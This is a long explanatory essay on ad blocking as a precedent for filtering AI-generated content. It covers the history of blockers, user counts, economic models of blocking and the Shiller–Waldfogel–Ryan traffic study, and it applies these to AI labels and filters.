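# Ad blocking as a precedent for filtering AI-generated content

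## What ad blockers do, who uses them, and why they are compared with AI filters

An ad blocker is software, usually a browser extension, that stops advertisements from loading or hides them on the page. Ad blocking dates back to the 1990s, and the first widely used browser extension for it appeared in 2002. About one billion people now block ads, according to recent estimates. Publishers (anyone who runs a site or channel and earns money from its audience) have objected for most of that time because advertising pays for much of what they give away.

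Some people now use AI content filters in much the same way. These settings or programs hide or demote posts, videos, images and search answers identified as AI-generated. A frequent target is "AI slop", a disparaging term for low-effort material mass-produced with AI. Governments have begun to require AI labels, which are visible notices that an item was made or altered with AI, and these labels make filtering easier. Nobody yet knows how producers of AI-generated content will respond in the long run. Ad blocking is an older case of many people removing something that others earn money by showing them. How well it works as a guide to AI filtering depends on technical and financial details.

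### How a page earns money and how a blocker interferes

When a browser opens an ad-supported page, the publisher's server sends the text of the article and the addresses of everything else the page needs, such as pictures and scripts. Some of those addresses belong to ad servers, which advertising companies run for many sites at once. The ad server sends an ad when the browser requests one. The advertiser pays when the ad is shown or when it is clicked, and part of that money goes to the publisher. ITIF (2017), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, describes a reinforcing cycle in which more visits bring more ad revenue, the site spends the revenue on more content, and the content brings more visits. Visitors who use ad blockers read the content without adding to the revenue.

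According to its help pages, the popular browser extension AdBlock compares the address of every request the browser makes with the rules in a filter list, a shared text file of addresses and page elements to block. If the address matches a rule, the extension cancels the request and the browser never downloads the advertisement. The advertiser then pays nothing, because the ad server never received a request to charge for (Gordon, Jerath and colleagues, 2020, *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets*).

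Some advertisements arrive inside the page itself, so the extension has no separate request to cancel. Instead, it adds a style rule that hides the matching element, although the browser still downloads it.

Ad-blocking rules are short. *How to write filters*, the guide to the rule language of Adblock Plus, the best-known blocker, explains the main types. The rule `/ads/*` cancels requests for anything in a folder called "ads", and `##.textad` hides every page element that a site's programmers gave the class name "textad". Rules can also block too much. Someone who writes the rule `adv` to catch advertising also blocks a page called "advice", and has to add the exception `@@advice` to get it back.

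A blocker of this kind recognises advertisements by where they come from and what programmers call them, not by how they look. This works because advertising companies deliver ads from their own machines, through code that has to be regular enough to run on thousands of sites. An AI-generated picture can sit on the same server as a photograph, under the same kind of name, so a filter needs an AI label, a guess from the picture's contents, or a provenance mark (machine-readable data, such as metadata or a watermark, that records how the file was made).

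Ad blocking also depends on a small number of people who keep the rules current. *Who Filters the Filters* (Snyder, Vastel and Livshits, 2018) studied EasyList, the most popular filter list, which Rick Petnel started in 2005. In February 2019 it held 71,217 rules, of which 33,703 block requests, 31,389 hide elements and 6,125 are exceptions. More than 6,000 people had registered on its forum, but the five most active contributors made 77% of the changes. The study also applied the list to 10,000 websites every day for 74 days, and about 90% of the request-blocking rules did nothing useful in that test.

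Ad blockers can reduce data use as well as remove ads. Garimella, Kostakis and Mathioudakis (2017), in *Ad-blocking*, loaded the front pages of 150 news sites and 30,000 news articles with and without each of five blocking tools. Four of the tools cut the data transferred by roughly 25 to 34%. The fifth, Ghostery, blocks nothing by default. Pages did not finish loading sooner on average, but the researchers note that readers may not notice because much of the remaining activity happens in the background.

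### From a student project to a browser feature

Henrik Aasted Sørensen wrote Adblock, the first widely used blocking extension, in 2002 as a university student in Copenhagen. An existing extension removed images by their size. Sørensen thought an image's address would be a better clue because ads tend to come from a few central places, according to Business Insider's *The inventor of the ad blocker tells us he wrote the code*. Adblock hid images after the browser had downloaded them, and each user had to keep their own list of rules.

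The programmer Wladimir Palant removed both limits. Palant (2017) recounts in *The semi-authoritative, semi-complete history of the Adblock Plus project* that he first offered the Adblock team code to cancel requests in 2003, gave up after a month, and published his own rewrite as Adblock Plus in January 2006. Within weeks, users could subscribe to ready-made filter lists. By November, Adblock Plus was the most popular extension on Mozilla's site.

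Palant's attitude changed as the program spread beyond its early users, who were experts and would have ignored advertisements anyway. When people began installing it for all their relatives, he came to fear that it would become "prevalent enough to kill off smaller websites". In 2011 he co-founded eyeo, which introduced Acceptable Ads, a scheme that lets through advertisements meeting certain standards of size and placement. This is a form of whitelisting, which means letting chosen ads or sites through a blocker, either by the user's choice or by a deal with the blocker's maker.

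An unrelated competing extension, also called AdBlock, reached Google Chrome in 2009. Raymond Hill later wrote uBlock, which Palant describes as a response to complaints that Adblock Plus was slow. Hill handed uBlock to another developer, then started again with a copy named uBlock Origin, and most users followed him.

Until 2015, people blocked ads mainly on desktop computers. That year Apple let iPhone and iPad owners install blockers for its Safari browser. Nieman Lab's *A blow for mobile advertising* (2015) warned in June that an extension would soon be able to remove the ads from most news sites and would very likely be popular. Apple released the update in September, and ad blockers reached the top of its paid-app chart when only a quarter of devices had the update, according to InfoQ (2015).

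Browser makers then began to build in ad blocking. In May 2016 Opera added a blocker to its standard desktop browser, which had about 60 million users, and to Opera Mini for Android, which had almost 120 million, according to Opera's *New technology significantly increases browser speed*. Google added limited blocking to Chrome in 2018, first in North America and Europe, and extended it worldwide in 2019. Gordon and colleagues observe that a company in both the browser and advertising businesses has reasons to block ads and reasons not to, and critics say Chrome blocks little. Google has also retired Manifest V2, the older framework on which many extensions ran. Chrome disabled these extensions for all users in July 2025, and its store removed the last of them on August 31, 2026, according to Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*. CyberInsider (2026) reported that uBlock Origin was among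 them. Its developers offer Chrome users uBlock Origin Lite, a version that complies with the newer framework.

### How many people block, and who is counting

In 2015, Adobe and PageFair, a company that sold publishers ways to recover revenue lost to ad blocking, estimated that 6% of the world's internet users blocked ads (Elmer-DeWitt, 2015, *Who are the biggest ad blockers?*). They also found 45 million users in the United States and worldwide growth of 41% in a year. In 2017, Garimella and colleagues cited industry estimates of around 200 million people blocking ads on desktop computers and 300 million on mobile devices.

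The fullest recent count, eyeo's *Ad-blocking report 2026* (2026), gives 1.1 billion monthly ad-blocker users in the last quarter of 2025, or 30% of the internet population, with 448 million on desktop and 629 million on mobile devices. Growth has come from phones in low- and middle-income countries, where people want to save data. In higher-income countries, the number of users has fallen by 14% since 2023. The worldwide share has declined over the past five years because the number of internet users grew faster than the number who block ads.

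eyeo makes Adblock Plus and runs the Acceptable Ads scheme, for which it charges large companies, so it gains when advertisers believe that a big and desirable audience lies behind blockers. Its definition is also generous. A user is anyone who deliberately took up a product that offers ad blocking as a feature, including browsers and VPNs (services that hide a user's location), which would seem to take in people who chose the product for some other reason.

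Ad-Shield, an advertising-technology firm that works with publishers, counted 976 million people who generate "dark traffic", meaning visits made with the strictest blockers, which hide even the visit from the publisher. Tobitt (2025), in *Adblockers stop publishers serving ads to (or even seeing) 1bn web users*, reports that this came to 18% of web traffic. Ad-Shield's total is close to eyeo's 1.1 billion but covers only the strictest blockers, and the two seem hard to reconcile. eyeo says that more than 400 million people use blockers that admit Acceptable Ads, which leaves at most about 700 million for anything stricter. Part of the explanation may be that Ad-Shield includes people who never chose to block. In its survey, 40% of respondents with dark traffic were unaware of it, and an employer, a school or security software had often turned blocking on for them.

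Survey estimates of ad blocker use depend on the question asked. EMARKETER's *FAQ on ad blocking* cites a January 2024 YouGov poll in which 52% of consumers across 48 markets had ever installed or used a blocker, and research by the survey company GWI in which 21% used one regularly and another 11% occasionally. Rates measured by detecting blockers on websites are much lower. Adblock Analytics (2025), a tracking site that doesn't name its operator, put blocking at 11.64% worldwide in April 2025, with 2% on news sites and 22% on computer and electronics sites. The category figures vary so much that some probably come from small samples. Still, publishers care about their own visitors, and a worldwide average can be badly wrong for any one site.

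About a third of people use an ad blocker at least sometimes, and ads are blocked on a smaller share of visits. The evidence probably doesn't support a more precise estimate. When the share of British people using ad blockers held at 22%, a spokesman for Adblock Plus told ITPro (*Ad blocking holds fast at 22% of Brits*) that the company had long expected national figures to level off between 25% and 30%. A 2025 table from eyeo, which makes Adblock Plus, puts the United Kingdom at 27% and the United States at 33%, but Indonesia at 41% and Japan at only 15%.

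### Four steps from hiding something to changing it

For ad blocking to tell anyone much about AI filters, the same chain of events has to be possible in both cases:

1. Software can identify the unwanted item.
2. Enough users hide it.
3. Its producer loses money.
4. The producer then changes what it makes.

The process stops if any step fails. Identifying advertisements is mostly a solved problem, though publishers and ad blockers still compete to outdo each other technically. Many people now use ad blockers, but this took most of two decades and owed much to products with blocking built in. Publishers then lose money almost automatically, since a cancelled request earns nothing. Their response is hard to predict, because a publisher with less income can show more advertisements to the remaining visitors, charge for access, refuse entry to people with blockers, pay for whitelisting, or spend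 less on articles.

AI content seems harder to identify than ads because it has nothing like an ad server's address. The financial effect of filtering also varies. A person who posts AI videos for a share of advertising income loses some of that income whenever a filter hides one. It is much less obvious what a search engine loses when a reader hides the AI answer above its results, since it does not sell that answer to the reader. And if an item costs almost nothing to make, its producer may continue even with a fraction of the former audience.

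### Two claims about incentives

People who argue about ad blocking tend to confuse two claims about that last step. The first is that blocking pushes producers to make what is blocked less annoying or better, as Palant hoped it would. In 2015, when Adblock Plus had 60 million active users, MIT Technology Review's *The Ad Blocking Kingpin Reshaping the Web as He Prefers It* described him as partly to blame for the danger to the free web and now convinced that he could repair it by rewarding advertisers who behaved.

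The other claim is that blocking cuts producers' income, so they spend less on content. The main evidence comes from *The effect of ad blocking on website traffic and quality* (2018), in which Shiller, Waldfogel and Ryan found that each additional percentage point of visitors who block ads lowers a site's traffic by 0.67% over 35 months, and that affected sites provide less content over time. Gordon and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which blocking destroys the ad-supported internet and leaves nothing to block. They also present the argument that blockers serve consumers, and consider the overall effect unclear.

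Both claims can be true, because the pressure to improve affects advertisements, while the loss of investment harms the articles beside them, which people with blockers want to read. Palant was therefore consistent in worrying about the articles while trying to improve the advertisements.

An ad blocker hides ads but can reduce funding for the articles that readers want, whereas an AI filter hides the same video that the producer pays to make, often with very little money. If hiding AI videos cuts a producer's income and the producer makes fewer of them, that is the same loss that publishers complain of, but it is what the filter's user wanted. Evidence that ad blocking leaves publishers with too little money would therefore suggest, as far as it carries over, that AI filters can work. It is harder to tell whether filters would push producers to improve. A producer whose AI videos people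 keep hiding might make better ones, go back to filming, or put more effort into passing the videos off as human work. AI filters can also harm work that users want to see, such as a reporter's article that gets hidden because it has an AI-made illustration at the top.

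## Economic models of what blocking does to producers

Economists have formally modeled both the claim that blocking pushes sites to improve and the claim that it reduces investment. They specify the players, usually a site and its users and sometimes advertisers or the company behind the blocker, and the order in which they act. They then work out what each player does if all of them anticipate the others' responses. Their results conflict on whether blocking lowers a site's income and whether it makes the site's content worse. Most of the conflict comes from a few assumptions, some of which do not hold for AI content.

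### Why people who don't block see more ads

Suppose a site has 100 users. Of these, 55 leave if it shows more than 3 ads, and the other 45 leave if it shows more than 6. Each ad that a user sees earns the site 1 unit. With 3 ads everybody stays and the site earns 300. With 6 ads only the 45 stay and it earns 270, so it shows 3. Then the 55 install ad blockers. They keep reading but earn the site nothing. Now 6 ads bring in 270 and 3 ads only 135, so the site doubles its ads to 6, and its income is a tenth lower than before.

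The number of ads rises because the 55 had been the reason to keep it down, and once they block, more ads can't drive them away. The increase isn't an attempt to win back lost money.

*Platform Siphoning* (Anderson and Gans, 2010) gave this argument its standard form, with television recorders such as TiVo as the main example. The model has one content provider. A user who watches gets a benefit of θ + λ(1 − x) − γa, where a is the ad load and θ and λ describe the content. Users differ in x, how far the content is from their taste, and in γ, how much they dislike ads. Advertisers pay less per viewer for each additional ad.

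Users move first. Each decides whether to pay a one-off cost p for something that removes all ads, and has to guess what the ad load will be. The provider then sees who has bought it and sets the ad load. In equilibrium the guesses are right, and the ad load satisfies

ε = p / (2(θ + λ) − p),

where ε is the percentage by which income per viewer rises when the ad load rises by 1%. Each further ad adds less than the one before, so ε falls as the load goes up. A lower p shrinks the right-hand side, and the two sides can then match only at a higher ad load. Cheaper blocking therefore means more ads.

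The size of the increase depends on the numbers assumed. Suppose that the price of an ad per viewer falls linearly with the ad load a, as 1 − a, that θ + λ is 1, and that the most ad-averse user has a γ of 1. Nobody blocks until the cost p drops to about 0.42, when the ad load is also about 0.42. The load rises to 0.47 at p = 0.2 and approaches 0.5, the load that earns most from viewers who never leave, as p approaches zero. The total rise is less than a fifth, so the doubling in the example of 100 users is largely due to its round numbers.

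The order of moves matters most. If the provider can fix its ad load before users decide whether to avoid ads, making ads easier to avoid leads to fewer of them, because the provider keeps the load just low enough that avoidance isn't worth the trouble. Anderson and Gans think this fits older habits such as leaving the room during the break. It would also fit a blocker that people rent, since they could cancel when the ads got lighter. In the example, a site that could commit to 3 ads would give the 55 no reason to install a blocker, and it would keep its 300. But once people have installed one, the site does better with 6 ads, so users who expect this install the blocker anyway.

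More ads lead more people to block, which leads to more ads again. Anderson and Gans prove that in their model this cycle stops at a single equilibrium, where some people still watch ads. Even when the provider is close to shutting down, it survives at break-even, because blocking is worthless if there is nothing left to watch, and enough users therefore choose not to block.

The provider still loses income at every level of blocking. Viewers who hate ads gain, and some of them start watching only because they can block ads. Viewers who keep watching ads are worse off, as are some who pay for blocking only because the number of ads rose. Advertisers can gain because more ad space lowers prices. If the provider can charge for access, its most profitable response when few people block is to show more ads and lower or drop the fee. Raising the fee and showing fewer ads is more profitable only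 when blocking is widespread.

As evidence, Anderson and Gans point to the growth of advertising time on American television while video recorders spread. This is consistent with their argument, though television changed in many other ways over those years. They also cite Grabowski and Vernon's 1992 finding that branded drug prices tended to rise more when more generics entered the market. One explanation is that the buyers who cared about price had switched to generics.

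### When blocking helps the site

A single site that charges nothing and shows everyone the same ads can't gain from ad blocking. It could have picked the same ad load before blocking, and at least as many people would have seen the ads. The 270 in the example was available without blocking. So blocking can help a site only if it lets the site do something it couldn't do alone.

*The Beneficial Effects of Ad Blockers* (Despotakis, Ravi and Srinivasan, 2020) argues that ad blockers can let platforms stop competing over the users who hate ads. Its model has two platforms and two groups of users. One group never blocks ads and has ad sensitivity β, and the other blocks them whenever it can and has ad sensitivity γ. Each platform first decides whether to ban blockers, allow them, or drop ads and charge a fee. The platforms then set their ad load or fee, and each user picks one platform.

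With two groups of size 1, β = 0.25 and γ = 1.25, the model's formulas give each platform an ad load of 1.33 and an income of 1.33 if both ban blockers. If both allow blockers, the ad load rises to 4, and each platform shows ads to half as many people and earns 2. Under a ban, both platforms show fewer ads to attract ad-averse users. Once those users block ads, neither platform has that reason to limit its ads. A platform that restores the ban on its own earns only 0.57, because most of the blocking users go to its rival.

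Users as a whole gain too in this example, because the total annoyance from ads falls by half. It falls from 1.67 to 0 for each person who blocks, but rises from 0.33 to 1 for each person who doesn't. Despotakis and colleagues also find cases in which nobody loses, where both platforms would have charged everyone a fee if blockers didn't exist.

The result depends on blocking and non-blocking users differing greatly in how much they dislike ads. If they dislike ads about equally, platforms earn more from a ban. The result also assumes that every user visits one of the two platforms, however heavy the ad load, which seems generous to the platforms. Despotakis and colleagues object to the installation cost in Anderson and Gans, which they think suits a physical recorder better than a free browser extension.

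A site can also gain from ad blocking without competition. Aseri, Dawande and colleagues (2020), in *Ad-Blockers*, study one website that can treat users who block ads differently from those who don't. The site first decides whether to let blocking users in without ads or require them to whitelist it in return for fewer ads. It then sets the ad load, separately for each group if it requires whitelisting. Turning people away makes the site less attractive to other users, who value it partly for its traffic.

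In the example of 100 users, the site could show 6 ads to the 45 and 3 ads to the 55, and earn 270 + 165 = 435, up from 300 before anyone blocked. It couldn't do this earlier because it had no way to tell the users apart, and anyone would have asked for the lighter version. Now it can tell them apart by who installs a blocker. Aseri and colleagues find that both groups of users can gain as well, if their alternatives to the site are worth little enough to them. They favor demanding whitelisting from only some of the blocking users.

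Both results assume that ads most annoy the people who block them, and there is some evidence for this. The American Marketing Association's *Ad Blockers Are an Opportunity Not a Threat* summarises research in which people who normally block ads spent 10 to 20% less time on a page when it forced banners on them, and rated the site lower. The ads were 190% more effective on people who don't block. A site therefore loses less from blocking than one would expect from the number of users who block ads.

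### What sites spend on their content

In these models, content quality mostly rises and falls with producers' income. In Anderson and Gans's model it falls, because the provider spreads the cost of better programmes over fewer people who see ads. They also expect content to become blander, because the people most willing to pay for blocking are those who value the content most, who are also the natural audience for niche programmes. Once they block ads, the provider earns nothing from pleasing them and shifts towards material that many people like a little.

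Gritckevich (2021), in *Essays on Digital Advertising*, added the company behind the blocker as a profit-seeking player. Gritckevich, Zsolt Katona and Miklos Sarvary published the same model in a journal as *Ad Blocking* (2022). Users in the model differ in how much they value quality, how much they dislike ads, and how hard they find it to install a blocker.

The game runs in this order:

1. The publisher chooses the quality of its content and pays for it.
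2. The blocking company announces the most ads it will let through.
3. Users decide whether to install the blocker.
4. The company asks the publisher for a fee and can otherwise block every ad.
5. The publisher sets the ad load for everyone else, and users decide whether to visit.

In the second step, the company has to let some ads through to earn a fee, but if it lets many through, few people install the blocker. When users vary as widely as the model allows, it shows blocker users about 42% of the ads that other visitors see. It then takes all the income from these ads as its fee, because the publisher would otherwise get nothing from those users. Sarvary said in Columbia Business School's *Online Content and the Ad Blocking Problem* that, in practice, blocking companies that whitelist ads "are taking a fee from the publisher's revenues".

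The publisher anticipates this when it chooses quality. Let P be the price of an ad view and cq² the cost of producing quality q. Without a blocker, and with the same wide range of users, the publisher chooses a quality of P/(4c). With a blocker, it chooses about P/(4c + 0.38P/K), where K measures how much trouble installation is for the most reluctant user. Quality approaches its old level only when K is so large that hardly anyone installs the blocker.

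On average, users lose more from worse content than they gain from fewer ads, unless they are all very similar. If everyone dislikes ads equally, blocking raises users' total benefit only when the person who cares least about quality cares at least 80% as much as the person who cares most. If everyone values quality equally, the least ad-averse person must dislike ads at least 78% as much as the most ad-averse. A publisher facing such similar users already takes nearly all their benefit through ads, so these users have little to lose when quality drops.

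Gritckevich also models a blocking company that charges its users instead of publishers. When users differ widely, this makes quality, the publisher's profit and users' total benefit higher than under whitelisting, but still lower than with no blocker. The company earns less this way, so it has no reason to switch.

The blocking company's fee can determine whether the publisher loses revenue. In the example of 100 users, whitelisting 3 ads for each of the 55 who block brings in 165. If the blocking company takes all of it, the site still earns 270. With any fee below 135, the site earns more than the 300 it had before blocking. Gritckevich is less optimistic and finds that users gain overall only when the company's share is under about 12% and users differ very widely in how they feel about ads. This is because the publisher in that model used to show many more ads to some of the people who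 now block, so the cap itself reduces its revenue. In the example, the cap takes nothing away because the 55 never saw more than 3 ads.

Despotakis and colleagues find the opposite effect on content when they extend their model to a platform like YouTube, which they say gives video makers 55% of its revenue. Because makers get a fixed share, they invest more when the platform earns more, so content improves wherever allowing ad blockers raises the platform's revenue enough.

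*Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026) models a platform that weighs advertising against what it can extract from its users, and finds that the platform invests less in its content when it earns more per ad. In the simplest case, with one item and one ad that annoys nobody, quality falls as the ad becomes more valuable and reaches zero at a value of about 0.37. The platform also shows this poorer item to more people. The model isn't about blocking, but by the same logic, something that made ads less valuable would give the platform a reason to improve its content.

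This result shows that the claim that lower income reduces spending on content assumes better content was bringing in enough extra ad income to pay for itself. The fall in traffic that Shiller and colleagues measured suggests that this assumption holds for many websites, but it need not hold for all.

### Whether the ads get better

*Ad Blockers and Ad Quality* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) presents one of the few of these models in which an advertiser can improve the ads that users block. The model includes an advertiser, a content platform and a mass of consumers, and the advertiser decides how much to spend on making its ad entertaining. The ad can also be useful, because it tells people about a product they might buy, but it is always something of a nuisance.

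In the model in *Ad Blockers and Ad Quality*, blocking removes from the audience people who would never have bought the product, so the advertiser stops paying to reach them. It can also push the advertiser to make a better ad, since likely buyers may otherwise block it. In the published version of the paper, the advertiser, the platform and consumers can all gain if the ad is a serious nuisance and moderately informative, or if it is a mild nuisance and few people in the audience are likely buyers.

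The gain isn't guaranteed. In the working paper, when the platform sets the price of advertising for itself, blocking can lower the quality of ads and leave consumers worse off. In an online supplement, Li and colleagues give the range in which only consumers gain and both the advertiser and the platform lose.

A larger doubt is that the basic model has a single advertiser. People block its ad if it is dull and don't if it is better, so the advertiser gets the full benefit of improving it. On the web, a user sees ads from hundreds of companies and makes one decision about whether to block them all. A company that pays for a better ad barely affects that decision, and it shares any benefit with the other advertisers. Blocking then leads to better ads only if someone acts for the whole group, as a whitelisting scheme with standards might.

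Other economists have found different ways for advertisers to respond. Gordon and colleagues report an argument by Chen and Liu that blocking encourages better ads when ads carry useful signals about the product. In an appendix, Despotakis and colleagues consider a company that puts a discount in its ads. The discount gives people who would have blocked the ads a reason to look at them, and the company charges less than it would if nobody could block. Peitz, Sobolev and Wegener (2023) point out in *Ad Blocking, Whitelisting, and Advertiser Competition* that an advertiser may buy too many ads to crowd out a competitor, a motive the other models leave out.

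Anderson and Gans note that if ads became so good that people wanted to watch them, nobody would avoid them. But advertisers would then no longer need to attach them to programmes, so the ads would not pay for television.

### Which assumptions carry over to AI content

All of these models involve two goods, an article and the ad that pays for it, whereas an AI video hidden by a filter is itself the product. In Gritckevich's model, blocking harms users by leaving them with worse articles. Filtering AI videos mostly avoids this harm, unless the same producer also makes something the viewer likes, as when a channel uses income from AI clips to pay for filmed ones.

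When a blocker cancels an ad, the publisher earns nothing for that space, but when a filter hides a video in a feed, the platform can show another video there and sell an ad beside it. A platform that earns the same from human and AI videos therefore loses little by offering a filter, so it has less reason to fight filters than a publisher has to fight ad blockers. It would lose more if it paid less for AI videos or sold the tools that make them.

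Production costs matter much more for AI filtering than in the models of ad blocking. In an invented example, each view earns 1 and 100 viewers are available. A human-made video costs 70 to make and leaves a profit of 30, while an AI video costs 1 and leaves 99. If the AI video is labeled as AI and h viewers hide it, its profit is 99 − h. A producer with time for only one video therefore earns more with AI as long as fewer than 69 viewers hide it.

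Ad blocking is nowhere near that level, even after two decades. About a third of people use an ad blocker at least sometimes. If the same share of viewers hid AI videos, the labelled video would still make a profit of 66, more than twice what the human-made one earns. A producer who can make both has no reason to stop making the AI video when 69 viewers have hidden it, because it covers its cost until 99 have.

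People who make videos without AI could benefit much sooner. Suppose AI videos have drawn away 40 of the 100 viewers, so a human-made video that costs 70 now earns only 60. If 10 of those 40 viewers hide AI videos and go back to human-made ones, the human-made video breaks even. Filters might therefore do more to keep human producers in business than to discourage AI producers.

The main danger in this example is that producers will leave off the label. An unlabelled AI video earns 99 however many people use filters, as long as the filters rely on labels and viewers can't tell that the video is AI-generated. The gain from leaving off the label is therefore h, the number of viewers who hide labelled videos. If 30 viewers hide them and the chance of detection is one in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 300 to make labelling more profitable. Some viewers will recognise the video anyway and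 may stop trusting the channel, which lowers the gain. Still, the incentive to evade grows as more people filter by label, and stronger demand for filtering doesn't fix that without enforcement.

The sorting of users probably does carry over to AI filters, since the people who switch one on are presumably those whom AI videos bother most. Anderson and Gans remark that it makes little difference where lost users go, so long as the ones who remain mind the ads less. By the same reasoning, a site that shows everyone the same page could add more AI material once the users who dislike it have filtered it out. The increase for everyone else may be small on recommendation feeds, because the platform can already choose a different mix for each person and doesn't need a filter to learn that someone skips AI videos.

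Sorting also gives people who make AI slop even less reason to improve it, because the viewers who notice clumsy work and would reward something better are likely to be the first to hide all AI content. The viewers who remain are easier to please.

The model by Li and colleagues fits AI filtering poorly for a related reason. In their model, an advertiser can keep people from blocking by making a better ad. A filter that acts on AI labels hides videos regardless of quality, so a maker can't reach the people who use it by spending more on quality. The maker can reach them by removing the label or by going back to filming. Spending more on quality would help only if the filter let through AI videos that met some standard, or if viewers could make exceptions for makers they liked.

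In the most directly relevant extension of Gritckevich's model, the platform does the blocking itself and aims for the greatest total benefit to everyone. Total benefit still ends up lower than with no blocking, because publishers expect the platform to restrict their ads after they have paid for good content, so they invest less. The problem goes away only if the platform commits to a limit on ads before publishers invest. Someone planning a careful film with AI-made scenes faces the same risk if a platform can later decide to hide everything with an AI label. A producer of cheap clips risks almost nothing, so uncertainty about future filters could drive out the better AI work first.

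Unwanted phone calls may be a closer match for AI-generated content than web advertising is, since the caller isn't paying for anything the person wants. Despotakis and colleagues describe a model by Hann and co-authors in which people avoid sales calls by joining a do-not-call list or screening their calls. Sellers call the remaining people more if those who joined the list were unlikely to buy, and less if those who joined were likely to buy. This suggests that the effect of filters on makers of AI videos depends on who uses them. If the users are mostly people who never watched AI videos, makers lose almost no views and have little reason to change. Filters would reduce their income only if people who had been watching switched them on.

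## What site and reader data show

The models disagree, so evidence from real sites matters. The main evidence comes from Shiller and colleagues, who followed thousands of websites for almost three years as blocking spread. Other researchers followed individuals, including readers of a newspaper's site and American online shoppers. The findings seem to conflict, because sites with many ad-blocking visitors lost traffic, yet readers who installed a blocker read more.

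### Traffic at 2,574 websites

The study combined PageFair's data on ad blocking with Alexa's data on site popularity. Site owners had installed PageFair's software to count visitors with blockers, which gave the share of each site's visitors who blocked ads. Alexa ranked about 34 million websites by their page views over the previous three months. The combined data covered 2,574 sites, with ranks from June 2013 to April 2016. The median site ranked about 210,000th in the world, and about 10% of its visitors blocked ads. The working paper, Shiller, Waldfogel and Ryan's *Will Ad Blocking Break the Internet?* (2017), describes the method most fully.

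The researchers couldn't see what these sites spent on content, and critics don't review websites systematically as they do films, so they inferred quality from traffic. A blocker makes a site more pleasant to visit, so if the site stays the same, its traffic should rise or hold steady. If traffic falls, the site must have become less appealing, but this method can't show why. The site may have published less, or it may have shown more ads to visitors who don't block them, as Anderson and Gans's model predicts.

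The basic regression is

Δ ln(rank) = α + γP + ε,

where Δ ln(rank) is the change in the logarithm of a site's rank over the 35 months, P is the share of its visitors who block ads, α is the change common to all sites, and ε is everything else. Alexa's most visited site has rank 1, so a rising rank number is bad news, and a positive γ means that sites with more blocking slid down the list. The estimate of γ was 0.63, with a standard error of 0.20. It takes account of the sites that fell off the bottom of Alexa's list, which must have dropped at least that far.

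P is the share of a site's visitors who blocked ads late in the period, but the regression treats it as the growth in that share since 2013. This assumes almost nobody blocked ads before then. The assumption is rough, since the working paper cites 39 million installed blockers in January 2012 and 198 million in June 2015.

Shiller and colleagues compared rank and traffic for almost 3,000 sites and found that a rank 1% worse goes with about 1.06% less traffic. Multiplying that by the 0.63% worsening in rank for each percentage point of visitors who block ads gives their main result, a 0.67% loss of traffic per point. A site where 12% of visitors block ads would lose about 8% of its traffic.

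The traffic loss took time to appear. PageFair's *The Hidden Cost of Adblock* (2017), a summary written for publishers, applies the estimates to a site where blocking grows from nothing to 25% of visitors. If the site's traffic starts at 100, it is 105, 103, 95, 89 and 84 at successive seven-month intervals. Visitors apparently enjoyed the site more without ads at first, but something later made it less attractive.

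### Did blocking cause the fall?

Sites with many ad-blocking visitors may have been declining anyway. To check, the researchers split the 35 months into five equal periods and estimated γ for each. It was −0.23 from June 2013 to January 2014, which means the sites that later had the most blocking were gaining on the others. In the next four periods it was 0.06, 0.31, 0.20 and 0.17. The decline therefore didn't start before blocking became common.

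This check is weaker than it looks, because the first period is used as the baseline, when blocking shouldn't yet have affected what sites publish, but blocking supposedly raised their traffic in that same period. A true baseline would show no relationship between blocking and traffic. These sites may instead have had a good 2013 and then fallen back. Controlling for each site's starting rank left γ almost unchanged at 0.65, which is some evidence against that explanation, but a starting rank doesn't show whether a site was in the middle of an unusually good run.

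The second check uses an instrument, a variable that affects a site's traffic only by changing how many of its visitors block ads. Shiller and colleagues used where a site's visitors lived. In 2015, about 25% of internet users in Germany blocked ads, compared with 21% in the United Kingdom and 16% in the United States. A site with a German audience therefore faced more ad blocking than one with an American audience, regardless of its quality.

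The working paper tried this with the ending of the site's address, such as ".de" or ".uk", and then with the countries its visitors came from. The estimates of γ were 0.76, 0.86 and 1.44, all larger than the basic estimate, but the first two are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The third is clearer, but it required filling in the visitors' countries for about 500 sites. The instruments also predict blocking only weakly, with F-statistics of about 10, 6 and 3, and economists usually want at least 10.

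In the published version, Shiller and colleagues use how close a site's visitors live to Germany, where the dominant blocker came from, as an instrument for ad blocking. The result is in the same direction as the main one but weaker. Location may also affect a site's traffic in other ways. For example, if Germans moved from websites to phone apps faster than others in those years, the estimate would wrongly count the lost traffic as an effect of ad blocking.

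In the published study, the researchers also counted the words on each site at the start and end of the period, using old copies of pages from the Internet Archive. Word counts fell at the sites with more blocking. This would be expected if those sites were investing less, whereas a site that had only added more ads would have had no reason to write less. Word count is a crude measure of quality, though, because a shorter page can be better.

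Blocking was harder to measure than traffic. Most site owners ran PageFair's counter for only a limited time, typically about 17 weeks, and only a third of the sites had joined before 2015. The study therefore has one blocking reading per site, usually from near the end of the period, and can't show that blocking at a particular site rose before its traffic fell. Random errors in that reading should make the effect look smaller than it is. Dropping sites with fewer than ten recorded visits raised the estimated effect, γ, from 0.63 to 0.91. The sample is also unusual because it includes only sites whose owners cared enough about blocking to install a counter.

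PageFair's engineers found that the browser toolbar Alexa used to count visits still recorded them when uBlock Origin was running. There is therefore little reason to worry that blockers hid visits from Alexa, which would have made sites with many blocking visitors seem to lose traffic when they hadn't.

Johnny Ryan, one of the three researchers, worked for PageFair, whose ad-recovery business benefits from evidence that ad blocking does damage. According to the working paper, PageFair checked the paper for accuracy but had no control over the findings, and the other two researchers received no payment.

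PageFair's own summary of the study gives 0.67% as the effect on small and medium sites, although that figure is the average for all the sites. It also states as fact that traffic fell because sites could no longer pay for content, which the researchers only presume. Blockthrough's *Adblock's impact on website traffic* promotes this summary alongside Blockthrough's own product for recovering lost ad income.

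The direction of the effect seems fairly believable, but its size is much less certain. Most later work citing Shiller and colleagues takes up other questions, such as privacy rules, cookies and whitelisting, so the 0.67% figure still rests mainly on one group of sites between 2013 and 2016. Blocking has since spread to phones, and Tobitt reports that publishers can't see some of it. Anyone repeating the study with a counter like PageFair's could miss many people who block ads.

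### From lost visits to lost income

Blocking reduces a site's income twice. Visitors who block earn it nothing, and over time it has fewer visitors of any kind. For a site where 20% of visitors block, Shiller and colleagues round the effect on traffic to 0.6 and calculate

(1 − 0.2 × 0.6) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.88 × 0.80 = 0.704.

The site loses about 30% of its income, with 20 percentage points from blocked ads and 10 from missing visits. At 12% blocking, the total loss is nearly 20%.

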